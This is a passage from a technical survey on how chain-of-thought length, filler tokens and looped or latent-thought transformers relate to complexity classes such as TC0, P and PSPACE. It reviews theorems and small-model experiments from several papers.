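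On their own, the direct-answer results are weak evidence for the theory, because the three-layer models also failed at addition modulo 7, doing no better than guessing. Three layers are enough in principle to solve this task at these lengths, so the models must have failed to learn it.

The hint models provide better evidence. Shallow models trained with running sums as labels did well on modular addition up to moderate lengths, so the extra labels fixed much of the learning problem. The same kind of labels helped little on permutation composition, where accuracy stayed at about 20% for most combinations of depth and length. The improvement on that task came from feeding the results back into the model. This matches the theory, which predicts that hints are enough for the parallel task but not for the serial one.

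Chains also did much better than hints on modular addition, especially for long lists, although that task doesn't require serial computation. A likely reason is that each step of a chain only adds one number to the last running sum, which is easy to learn, while the hint model must learn to add up the whole list at once. Some of the advantage of chains on the serial tasks is probably also due to easier learning.

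The failure at six permutations came too early to be a limit on what 12 layers can express. Merrill and Sabharwal's 6-layer transformers could follow about 23 moves in A5, and they trained on only about one and a half times as many examples as Li and colleagues' models, which trained on 64 million each. The two training setups differed, and spelling out each permutation in digits may have made the task harder to learn. Li and colleagues' experiment shows that a chain makes the shell game far easier for a small transformer to learn, but it doesn't measure how many moves a transformer of a given depth can follow without a chain.

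The tasks are also easier than the theory's worst cases. Cryptographers conjecture that no parallel method can substantially speed up iterated squaring when the modulus is very large and its prime factors are secret. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't meet these conditions. When the modulus is a known prime p, a solver can replace the exponent 2ⁿ with its remainder after division by p − 1. For p below 1,000, the remaining calculation takes about ten squarings, however large n is. In the circuit task, one-layer models scored 62% to 75% on circuits of 31 and 63 gates, and adding layers didn't reliably help. In random circuits, the last gate often depends on only a few others, so a model can often get the answer without tracing a long path.

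*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) made a similar comparison on symbolic reasoning tasks with adjustable complexity. The researchers trained transformers either to give only the final answer or to write the steps first. Writing the steps generally improved performance, but how much depended on the task's complexity.

### How the chains were scored

In the chain setting, Li and colleagues gave each model the correct chain, rather than having it write its own, and measured how often it predicted every token correctly given the correct tokens before it. A model that does this would also have written the correct chain by itself, since each token it wrote would match the one it was given. A model can also make a mistake along the way and still reach the right answer, so the score is a lower bound on the accuracy of the final answers.

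The test can't measure what happens after a mistake. A model that writes one wrong arrangement in a shell game has to continue from it, and training on correct chains gives it no practice in noticing or repairing the error. The researchers also designed the chain format for each task and tested the models only on problems of the same length as those in training. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model would find a useful sequence of steps by itself or could keep going for longer than it had in training.

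Mistakes matter more as chains get longer. If a model gets each token right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 250-token chain without a mistake about 78% of the time. It would average about 33 mistakes in a 32,768-token chain. To use anything like three million layer steps for one connected calculation, a model needs a far lower error rate or a way to catch and correct its errors.

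## What chains of different lengths make possible

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal treat the length of the chain as a resource, like a computer's time or memory. They write CoT(t) for the set of problems that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve by writing t tokens before they answer, where t can grow with the input length n. Their main result compares this set with the classes for time and memory:

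- TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)
- CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²), up to logarithmic factors

TIME(t) contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a sequential computer, solves in about t steps. SPACE(s) contains those it solves with about s cells of memory. On an input of length n, a chain of t tokens can do anything a Turing machine can do in t steps. It can't do more than a Turing machine with about t + log n cells of memory, or more than one that runs for about t² + n² steps.

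### One token for each step of a Turing machine

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head positioned over one cell, and a state from a finite list. At each step it reads the symbol under the head. A fixed table then determines which symbol to write there, which way to move the head and which state to enter.

A transformer can't overwrite earlier text, so it can't keep an up-to-date copy of the tape. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each token instead records what changed in one step: the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. Suppose a machine starts on a blank tape and its first four steps are:

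| Step | Cell under the head | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a | Right |
| 2 | 1 | b | Right |
| 3 | 2 | c | Left |
| 4 | 1 | d | Left |

The tokens don't contain the second column, so the model has to compute it. Kolaitis and Sengupta break this computation into three operations. For step 5, the model adds up the moves (1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0), finds the last step at which the head was over cell 0 (step 1), and copies the symbol written then (a). A feed-forward network then looks up what the machine does next, and the model writes that as the fifth token. These operations take the same number of layers however long the chain is.

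But attention computes averages, and the head's position is a sum. At position i, averaging the moves gives h/i instead of the cell number h. Cell 3 would appear as 3/10 at position 10 and as 3/50 at position 50, so the model couldn't match the two visits. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with what they call the layer-norm hash. The model forms the vector (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i) and applies layer normalization, a standard part of transformers that rescales a vector to a fixed length. Dividing every entry by i changes the vector's length but not its direction, so the normalized vector depends only on h.

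The attention score between the hashes of cells q and k is then (qk + 1)/√((q² + 1)(k² + 1)), which equals 1 if q = k and is smaller otherwise. For cells 3 and 3 it is 10/10 = 1, and for cells 3 and 4 it is 13/√170 ≈ 0.997. The earlier visits to the same cell therefore get the highest score, and a second term in the score selects the latest one.

Unlike Li and colleagues' gate-by-gate construction, Merrill and Sabharwal's uses the same weights at every input length, but it needs more numerical precision as inputs get longer.

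Their upper bounds come from the reverse simulation, in which a Turing machine runs the transformer. Each of the n + t positions attends to at most n + t others, and each pair takes a few steps of arithmetic, so the total is about t² + n² steps. To save memory instead, the machine stores only the t generated tokens and computes each new one from scratch, clearing its working memory after each token. This computation takes about log n cells.

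### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial chains

With precision that grows like log n, the results are:

| Tokens written | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Every regular language and every problem a Turing machine solves in linear time, but nothing that needs much more than quadratic time or linear memory |
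| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the weaker result that transformers with logarithmic chains stay within L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. L contains TC0 and may be larger, so a short chain could still have added something, although they knew of no problem where it would. Li and colleagues showed with a simple argument that transformers with logarithmic chains stay within TC0.

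Suppose a model with a vocabulary of two tokens writes a chain of ten tokens. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible chains, and a circuit can check them all in parallel. For each chain, it checks whether every token is the one the model would have written after the input and the earlier tokens. The chain already contains those earlier tokens, so the ten checks can also run in parallel. Exactly one chain passes every check, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. The circuit is only slightly deeper than one forward pass.

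A circuit that tries every possible chain of T binary tokens in parallel needs 2ᵀ branches. If T = c log₂ n, there are nᶜ branches, so the circuit still has polynomial size and constant depth. With 1,000 tokens, there are about 10³⁰¹ branches, which is far too many to build. The argument also doesn't apply to a model that writes many tokens at each step, so text diffusion models may be able to do more in a logarithmic number of steps.

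The theorem shows that chains of logarithmic length don't enlarge the class of solvable problems as inputs grow, but a polynomial number of chains can still be too many to check in practice. With a vocabulary of 200,000, ten tokens allow about 10⁵³ chains, so no real machine could replace ten ordinary tokens by checking every possibility.

Linear chains can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, as in the written-out shell game. The sets of strings these machines recognize are called regular languages. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction recognizes any regular language with n + 1 tokens, one for the state after each of the n input symbols and one for the answer. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no logarithmic chain can solve the S5 word problem at every input length.

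Transformers with linear-length chains probably can't recognize every context-free language. These languages describe nested structures such as brackets and the syntax of programming languages. If linear chains were enough, simulating the transformer would give a roughly quadratic recognition algorithm. The fastest algorithms Merrill and Sabharwal knew of are slower than that, taking about as long as multiplying two n × n matrices.

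Transformers with chains of polynomial length solve exactly the problems in P. This result was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. Li and colleagues get P/poly instead, the class of problems with polynomial-size circuits, because they allow a different model for each input length. Unless P = NP, though, no chain of polynomial length is enough to solve every instance of an NP-complete problem such as 3-SAT.

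### Arithmetic and dynamic programming

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved similar results for chains that resemble ordinary worked solutions. These chains are much closer to the reasoning a language model writes than a log of a Turing machine's moves is. The first two tasks are evaluating an arithmetic expression and solving a system of linear equations. Both use arithmetic modulo a prime p, so that every number is a single token.

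Each step of the arithmetic chain does one operation and copies the rest of the expression. Modulo 11, for example, (7 + 8) × (2 + 1) becomes 4 × (2 + 1), then 4 × 3, then 1. The chain for equations is Gaussian elimination, which removes one variable at a time. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers, logarithmic precision and polynomial width can solve either task directly at every length. With a chain, five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for equations, and the width can stay fixed as the problems grow.

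Feng and colleagues also cover dynamic programming, a general method that splits a problem into subproblems and solves them in order, reusing earlier answers. One example is edit distance, the lowest cost of turning one string into another by inserting, deleting and replacing symbols. Let D(j, k) be the cost of turning the first j symbols of one string into the first k symbols of the other. Then D(j, k) is the smallest of three numbers:

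- D(j − 1, k) plus the cost of a deletion;
- D(j, k − 1) plus the cost of an insertion;
- D(j − 1, k − 1) plus the cost of a replacement, or plus nothing if the two symbols match.

The chain lists the values of D in order, ending with the value for the full strings. Under mild conditions, a transformer of constant size can write such a chain for any dynamic program in which each entry depends on a fixed number of inputs and earlier entries. The theorem assumes that each step feeds a whole vector back to the input, which can carry more information than the single token a language model feeds back.

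Feng and colleagues trained small transformers to do arithmetic, solve equations, compute edit distance and find the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Each training set had a million examples. Three-layer models that wrote chains were almost perfect on every task at every difficulty. Models of three to five layers that answered directly mostly scored below 60%, and they got worse as the inputs grew.

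Unlike the models in Li and colleagues' experiments, these models wrote their own chains, so an early mistake could make the rest of the chain wrong. Some chains had about 500 tokens, and to complete 99% of those without a mistake, a model can make only about one error in 50,000 tokens. Small transformers can evidently learn a fixed procedure very reliably. In one arithmetic test, accuracy exceeded 95% even when 30% of the training examples had a missing step and a corrupted token. A model trained on expressions with up to 15 operators also did well on expressions with 16 to 18, though that is a small extension.

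The experiments are weaker evidence about serial computation. They had no "hint" setting like Li and colleagues', so the extra labels in the chains may explain part of the gap. None of the four tasks is inherently serial. Edit distance, for instance, is a shortest-path problem on a grid, and a parallel machine can solve it by repeatedly combining shorter paths into longer ones. Feng and colleagues' theorems concern the gap between constant depth and slightly growing depth, and a three-layer model could fail because its depth is constant or because direct answers are hard to learn.

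### How long a chain has to be

Merrill and Sabharwal's time bound implies that some problems need long chains. If every Turing machine for a problem needs about n⁶ steps, a chain that solves it must have about n³ tokens, since a Turing machine could simulate a shorter chain in fewer steps. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that such problems exist for every power of n. But Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that there are almost no proven time bounds of this kind for specific problems. Researchers therefore have to restrict how the transformer works to get useful limits for familiar tasks.

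Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, assume that each attention head copies from exactly one position, the one with the highest score. In this model they proved, without relying on any conjecture, that a chain must have at least on the order of:

- N tokens for the parity of N bits;
- N tokens for the middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers;
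- N tokens for the median of N numbers;
- |E| log |V| tokens to decide whether a path connects two points in a network with |E| links and |V| points.

They also found chains that match these limits or come within a logarithmic factor. Schoolbook multiplication takes about N² tokens, for example, but a chain based on the Fourier transform needs only about N log N.

The proof for parity starts by fixing some of the input bits so that they attract the attention heads. Each vector in the model then depends on at most a constant number of the remaining free bits. Fixing a few more bits for each token in the chain makes that token independent of the rest of the input. If the chain is much shorter than the input, this determines every token and the final answer while many bits are still free. But flipping any free bit changes the parity, so the model must be wrong on some input.

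Amiri and colleagues tested this with transformers trained on strings of up to 500 bits. The full chain gives the running parity after every bit, and shortened chains keep only every k-th value. The models succeeded only up to about k = 3.

Parity, multiplication and the median are all in TC0, though. Li and colleagues showed that transformers with logarithmic precision and polynomially wide vectors can solve everything in TC0 without a chain, because their attention can average over many positions. The linear bounds for these tasks therefore depend on assuming hard attention, and don't show that the tasks require serial steps. Amiri and colleagues defend the bounds as a guide to practice because real transformers struggle to learn functions like parity, in which every bit affects the answer, on long inputs. They leave open whether a more realistic model could learn a much shorter chain.

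Tomlinson and colleagues limit the flow of information instead. In their model, if the text is cut in two at any point, only a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of tokens can pass from the first part to the second during each step. They proved that three tasks then need chains at least proportional to the input length: deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, finding two numbers whose sum with the last number is a multiple of m, and deciding whether a path exists in a network. Parity needs no chain in this model, because a single bit can carry the parity of the first part across the cut. Two reasonable abstractions of a transformer therefore lead to opposite conclusions about parity, so how informative a lower bound is depends on the model used to prove it.

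A chain can also be much shorter than the input. In Tomlinson and colleagues' model, following k links through a table with n entries takes k tokens, even if n is much larger than k.

They also tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, on inputs of 5 to 101 items. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect on all three tasks, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to the input. When they switched off internal reasoning and asked for a written chain of 50 or 100 words, accuracy improved only partly. At 200 words, it was nearly perfect on two of the tasks even with 101 items. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on some tasks with 101 items. Linear growth fits the theory, but a model that goes through a list item by item would also produce it, whether or not a shorter method exists.

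### Erasing old tokens

In an ordinary chain, everything the model writes stays in the context window, the text a model can read at once. A computation of a million steps takes up about a million tokens of that window, even if it needs only a thousand cells of memory. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) added a rule for deleting old work. The model writes one marker before it starts a subproblem, another between the working and the result, and a third after the result. When the third marker appears, a simple program deletes the working and all three markers, leaving the result. Subproblems can contain other subproblems, like nested function calls.

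They proved that a transformer with this rule can simulate a Turing machine that uses T steps and S cells of memory. The transformer writes about T tokens and never holds more than about S at once. If it summarized its state after every step, it would write about T × S tokens. In Yang and colleagues' construction, it waits until the text is about twice as long as the state before summarizing. With a state of 1,000 tokens, it writes about 1,000 new tokens before each 1,000-token summary, so the summaries only double the total. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that models that see only their latest s tokens can solve exactly the problems solvable with about s cells of memory, but the simulation takes about T × S tokens.

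With a window of polynomial size, PENCIL can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than P. But the chain may have to be exponentially long, because erasing tokens reduces the memory needed but not the number of steps.

Yang and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters to solve Einstein's puzzle, which involves working out who owns the fish from clues about five houses. Accuracy was 97% when the models erased parts of their chain of thought and 25%, close to guessing, when they didn't. The context window was 2,048 tokens, while the longest text was 151,192 tokens without erasing and 3,335 with it. The ordinary chains couldn't fit, so the difference in accuracy reflects running out of memory and is little evidence about which method reasons better. In a separate test on formulas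 of three to six variables, with no limit on the window, the models with erasing still learned with less computation, because attention requires fewer operations on shorter texts.

### How idealized the transformers are

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction differs from a standard transformer in several ways. Its attention divides weight equally among the positions with the highest score and ignores the rest, while real transformers use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. A position in the construction can't attend to itself. Layer normalization can act on a selected part of a vector, while real models normalize the whole vector.

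The layer-norm hash shows why these details matter. For cells 100 and 101, the score is about 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁹, and a 32-bit number rounds that to 1, so the model can no longer tell the two cells apart. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, compared what different constructions need to simulate t steps:

| Construction | Layers | Vector width | Bits of precision | Tokens written | Attention |
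|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Constant | Constant | log t | t | Hard |
| Li and colleagues | Constant | log t | Constant | t log t | Softmax |
| Jiang and colleagues | Constant | Constant | t | Exponential in t | Softmax |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | log t | log t | log log t | t | Softmax |

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), the source for the third row, shows that softmax transformers of fixed size can carry out any computation if the chain is long enough. The exponential slowdown makes this a theoretical result. Brösamle and Eckstein's construction is more practical. It stores positions in binary, using only the values −1, 0 and 1, so different positions get clearly different scores. They calculate that the 16-bit format common in real models is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, but the model has to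 get slightly deeper and wider as the chain grows.

They then trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by trial and backtracking. Models that periodically replaced their text with a summary solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size with ordinary chains failed beyond a certain length. Enlarging the ordinary-chain models helped, but raising precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. This fits better with a theory in which model size must grow with chain length than with one in which precision must. However, all of these constructions depend on exact weights that someone chose by hand.

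A deployed model also has a fixed size, precision and context window. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) objects that most theorems about Turing machines describe a family of ever larger models, so they don't show that a single model can carry out every computation. With a fixed model, the system's computing power depends on how the surrounding software handles text that no longer fits in the window. If the software replaces old text with a summary of limited length, the system has only constant memory. If it adds new tokens to the end of a queue and feeds the model from the front, the system has memory proportional to the input. With unlimited external storage, the system can be as powerful as any computer. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) describes a design that combines such storage with PENCIL's erasing rule.

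## Filler tokens and looped models: separating feedback from extra tokens

A chain of thought gives the model more positions to compute on, and each new token carries a result from the top layer back to the first. Models that have only one of these features help show which one adds serial depth. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, add positions without feedback. Looped transformers and "continuous thought" models feed results back without writing text.

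### Why dots add width

In their 2022 paper on few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, Jason Wei and colleagues prompted large models to write dots instead of reasoning, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. The models did about as well as when they answered immediately. Wei and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone doesn't explain why chain of thought helps.

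But dots add only parallel computation. Each dot adds a position that goes through all the layers, and later positions can attend to its vectors. However, the token that returns to the first layer is a dot whatever the model has computed, even if the model writes the dots itself, one at a time. With 96 layers and a thousand dots, the longest chain of dependent steps is still 96 layers long.

The 3SUM problem shows how the extra positions can help. Given a list of short digit strings, the task is to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries and keeping only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. With one dot for each pair of strings, a model can add up every pair in one layer, look for a third string that completes each sum in the next, and then check whether any pair has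 a match. A list of 12 strings needs 66 dots, and longer lists need more dots but no more layers.

A polynomial number of dots can't take a model beyond TC0, because a forward pass over N positions corresponds to a circuit of constant depth and size polynomial in N. With n input tokens and n² dots, N is n + n². If the circuit has about N³ gates, the dots increase the number of gates from about n³ to about n⁶, which is still polynomial in n, and the depth doesn't change.

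Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that transformers with padding can also solve every problem in TC0. They used an older result that TC0 contains exactly the problems expressible in a logic with phrases such as "for some position i", "for every position i" and "for most pairs of positions i and j". For a formula with k variables and an input of length n, nᵏ blank tokens provide one token for each combination of values. Each layer then evaluates one more part of the formula for all combinations at once. The formula is the same for every input, so the number of layers is fixed.

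London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, reached similar results by assigning blank tokens to the gates and wires of a circuit, with two transformer layers computing each level of the circuit. At constant precision, they proved without relying on any conjecture that blank tokens enlarge the set of solvable problems, at least if each input length n can have its own model. At this precision, transformers without blank tokens can solve only problems that have circuits of size at most a fixed power of n, and some problems in AC0 need larger circuits. They couldn't prove a strict gain at logarithmic precision, because too little is known about which problems require large TC0 circuits.

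London and Kanade also proved that blank tokens can't replace layers. For any fixed number of layers at constant precision, there are problems that a model can't solve with any polynomial number of blank tokens, but that a deeper model with blank tokens can.

### Training models to use filler

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained four-layer transformers with 34 million parameters on 3SUM. With lists of 6 three-digit strings, the models learned the task with or without filler dots. With 12 strings, the models with dots reached 100% accuracy, while those without dots reached 66%, close to guessing, despite training five times as long.

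They checked that the dots took part in the computation by freezing a trained model, giving it fewer dots and retraining only its last attention layer. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of the dots. This fits the pairwise method, because they had supplied about twice as many dots as there were pairs.

Their second task was to count the pairs in a list that add up to zero, after a code had shifted every digit. The code came at the end of the input, so the positions holding the list couldn't use it. The filler repeated the list after the code, with dots in between. The best models scored 93.6% with filler, 95.1% with a chain of thought and 78.7% with neither. Part of the benefit of filler can therefore come from its position, since tokens after a question can attend to all of it.

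The models learned to use dots only with particular training data. In the successful 3SUM runs, half the training examples contained written chains that listed the sum of every pair, a parallel method. Models trained only on dots stayed at about 71% accuracy on lists of 14 strings, no better than without dots. Pfau and colleagues also tried chains in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they do in most human reasoning. In eight of nine runs, models trained on these chains didn't learn to use dots.

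London and Kanade had the same difficulty with parity. Their two-layer models never beat chance when trained only on the final answer, so they added labels for a shallow method. The method tests whether the input has at least j ones, for each j from 1 to n, then alternately adds and subtracts the results. If the input has three ones, the first three tests give 1 and the rest give 0, so the result is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means the number of ones is odd.

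The models with one blank token per test learned parity on longer inputs than any others in the experiment. Without blank tokens, a model that could attend only to earlier text fell to chance accuracy by 100 bits, but one that could attend to the whole input was nearly perfect up to about 200 bits. Much of the benefit of blank tokens therefore came from getting around the restriction to earlier text. However, the model that failed by 100 bits also trained with different extra labels (the running parity), which may be harder to learn, so the difference in accuracy may not be due to attention alone.

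### Filler tokens in large models

Language models from before 2024 mostly gained nothing from filler. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. Some more recent models do benefit. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, required models to answer 907 mostly easy competition problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.2% right, and 51.0% when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. Dots, placeholder Latin text and repeating the problem five times each helped about as much. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the earliest model with a measurable gain.

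Greenblatt also tested generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, and the results varied widely between models:

| Model | No filler | Counting to 100 | Problem given 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
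| Qwen3 235B | 16.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |

A gain could come from the prompt rather than from extra computation, because models are sensitive to small changes in how a question is worded. Opus 4.5's accuracy on the competition problems rose gradually with the amount of filler, from 49.0% with a count to 30 to 51.5% with a count to 1,000, which fits extra computation better. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) provides more direct evidence by tracing information from the question through the filler to the answer in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. When the researchers replaced the stored vectors at the filler positions with those from another question, the model gave the other question's answer.

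Whether filler helps also depends on the task and the filler. DeepSeek V3 did not improve significantly in Greenblatt's arithmetic test, although it evidently computes on filler in other tasks. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports gains for a version of Qwen3 235B on three synthetic tasks. But in one multiplication test where that model already scored 90.6%, using Fibonacci numbers as filler added 1.5 points, while using lists of animals or colors reduced accuracy to almost zero.

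These gains show that some large models can use extra positions without special training. They aren't evidence of greater serial depth, because all the filler goes through the same layers in one pass. One of Greenblatt's examples is (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means division rounded down. Five of its six operations must happen in order, and a network with dozens of layers may be able to do all five in one pass. The model could use the extra positions to do parts of each operation in parallel, such as multiplying digits. A written chain helps far more than filler. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems with up to 12,000 reasoning tokens, compared with about 51% with filler.

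### Feeding back vectors instead of text

A looped transformer runs its input through a block of layers, then sends the resulting vectors through the same block again. Each position's output becomes its input to the next loop, so that loop can build on the results from all positions at once. Running a block of 8 layers 12 times allows a chain of 96 layer steps with the parameters of only 8 layers. The designer can also let the number of loops grow with the input.

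Chain of continuous thought, or Coconut, introduced by Shibo Hao and colleagues in 2024, is closer to ordinary text generation. It feeds the top layer's vector back in as the next input, instead of a generated token. Training starts with written chains and gradually replaces more of their steps with vectors. Each continuous thought takes a full pass, so it can add as much serial depth as a written token. Theoretical work has shown that a single vector can represent several lines of reasoning at once.

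In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a model that writes ordinary text, but the input for each step combines the chosen token with the previous top-layer vector. They point out that this widens the channel back to the first layer but does not increase serial depth when the model writes.

*Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a method that adds depth per token. The method inserts K continuous thoughts after each token and passes the last one to the next token's computation, so a model with L layers can perform up to about (K + 1) × L × T layer steps over a text of T tokens.

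### Chains and loops compared

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) uses "latent thought" for both looping and Coconut. It compares how many steps each method needs to evaluate a network of simple operations, such as a logic circuit. A written chain records one result at a time, so it takes a number of tokens proportional to the network's size. The vectors in latent thought can hold every result from one level, so the number of iterations is proportional to the network's depth.

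The circuit with a million gates in ten levels would therefore need only about ten loops, compared with a million tokens at one gate per token. But if each of 1,000 gates depends on the one before, both methods need about 1,000 steps. The theorem for latent thought assumes that the model grows with the circuit, so a small network can't evaluate a million gates in ten loops.

Xu and Sato turn this difference into a separation between complexity classes. TCᵏ is the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits with majority gates and depth proportional to (log n)ᵏ. With logarithmic precision and vectors of polynomial width:

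- latent thought with (log n)ᵏ iterations solves exactly the problems in TCᵏ;
- a chain of (log n)ᵏ tokens solves only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹.

If the two classes differ, latent thought can solve problems that a chain can't solve in the same number of steps. Chains are limited because a circuit can check all possible chains of log n tokens in parallel. When n is a million, log n is about 20 and (log n)² is about 400. A chain of 400 tokens splits into 20 blocks of 20, and a constant-depth circuit can replace each block. The whole chain then needs depth proportional to 20, while 400 loops can provide depth proportional to 400. Loops can't be compressed this way because each one passes on too much information for a circuit to try every possibility.

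For example, with padding, about log n loops are enough to solve graph connectivity, but about log n written tokens probably aren't. *To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025), an earlier version of the comparison, also lists context-free languages as a problem that (log n)² loops can solve and (log n)² tokens can't. The paper's bound doesn't establish this, because it doesn't rule out any problem in TC¹ for a chain of (log n)² tokens. Context-free languages are in TC¹ because, by Merrill and Sabharwal's padding results, log n loops are enough for them.

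The advantage of looping is in the number of steps. For inherently serial problems, no fixed power of log n loops is enough. A looped model has to run for many more, and it then loses most of its advantage in speed. When generation involves no randomness, T loops can do anything that T written tokens can, as Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues showed in 2025. (Text models that fill in many blanks at each step are closely related to padded looped transformers.)

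A loop also takes more total computation than a chain-of-thought step, because it recomputes every position, while a chain computes one new position per token and reuses stored vectors for the rest. Xu and Sato argue that the delay per step is still comparable, because generating one token at a time leaves much of a processor idle.

### Random choices

Chains may have an advantage over loops because they can carry out randomized algorithms. When a model samples its tokens at random, later steps can depend on the tokens it drew. Xu and Sato's latent models, by contrast, compute deterministically until they produce an output token.

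One example is counting the solutions of a logical formula made of alternatives, such as "(A and B) or (C and not D)". Counting them exactly is believed to be intractable, but a randomized algorithm can quickly estimate the number by sampling, with a high probability of being within any chosen percentage of the true count. No equally good deterministic method is known. If some problems of this kind have an efficient randomized approximation but no efficient deterministic one, then chains of polynomial length can approximate counts that latent thought can't.

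That condition is less certain than TC0 ≠ NC1 or NC ≠ P. Many complexity theorists expect that any efficient randomized algorithm can be made deterministic without becoming much slower. The usual strong form of that conjecture implies the same for efficient randomized approximation, which would eliminate Xu and Sato's separation. A designer could also remove the difference by giving a looped model random bits as input. Sampling can still be useful in practice, since known randomized methods are often simpler and faster. In Xu and Sato's experiments on coloring graphs at random, chains produced a more even spread of valid colorings than looped models did.

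### What trained models achieve

Xu and Sato also trained small models on four tasks with fast parallel solutions. They varied the number of loops and shortened the chains to different lengths:

| Task | Looped model | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Composing 64 group elements | 0.8% with 4 loops, 100% with 6 | 0.8% with 16 steps, 100% with 32 |
| Graph connectivity | 95.8% with 4 loops, 99.0% with 8 | 81.4% with 16 steps, 100% with 64 |
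| Arithmetic | 99.4% with 4 loops, 99.7% with 8 | 47.6% with 16 steps, 82.5% with 64 |
| Edit distance | 72.9% with 4 loops, 90.7% with 8 | 80.9% with 16 steps, 94.8% with 64 |

The first row fits the theory closely. Combining 64 elements in pairs takes six rounds, and the looped model went from chance accuracy with four loops to perfect accuracy with six. On the other tasks, looped models generally needed fewer steps than chain-of-thought models for the same accuracy, although the longest chains did better on connectivity and edit distance. All four tasks favor looping by design, and the two kinds of model were trained differently, so the results don't show which would do better at general reasoning.

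In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new symbols to a model's vocabulary and trained it to reason in sequences of up to 128 of these symbols, instead of in words, before answering. The model chooses each symbol after reading the earlier ones, so the sequence feeds earlier results back into the computation, unlike filler dots. Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 90.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, using an average of 144 tokens including the answer. The same model trained to reason in words scored 92.6% with 1,671 tokens.

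A version with pause tokens used almost the same number of tokens, 142, and scored 78.6%. The original model scored 82.4% but wrote 1,205 tokens on average. Feedback may not explain all of the 12-point gap between pause tokens and the new symbols, because the model with symbols also had much more elaborate training. With reinforcement learning alone, it scored only 82.0%. Shuffling the symbols reduced the fully trained model's accuracy by about 8 points, so their order matters.

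The savings were smaller on harder problems, such as those from the 2025 AIME, where the model with symbols averaged 3,438 tokens. At most 128 of these could be symbols, so on average it wrote more than 3,300 tokens of ordinary text after them, which probably included much of the reasoning.

Wang and colleagues tested vector feedback at a larger scale, training models with a billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. Exact training would process the text one token at a time, as with an RNN, so they made up to three passes over the text, processing all the tokens in parallel in each pass and using the vectors from the pass before. After further training to follow instructions, their best model scored 68.1% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with feedback switched off and 70.7% with it on. A second pass over the prompt raised this to 73.1%. A standard model scored 68.4% after the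 same number of training tokens and 70.1% after a trillion. Training the feedback model took about as much computation as training a standard model on 600 billion tokens.

The gain is real but modest, and it probably doesn't come from long calculations inside the vectors. In another test, Wang and colleagues took four finished MATH-500 solutions, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct the model's internal vectors from the text. Three parallel passes recovered them almost exactly, and the predicted next token matched at 99.88% of positions. Three passes allow only three times as many layer steps as the model has layers. So, given the text, almost nothing in the vectors required a longer chain of steps to compute, and any longer serial computation in those solutions went through the written tokens.

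## Parallel sampling and voting compared with longer chains

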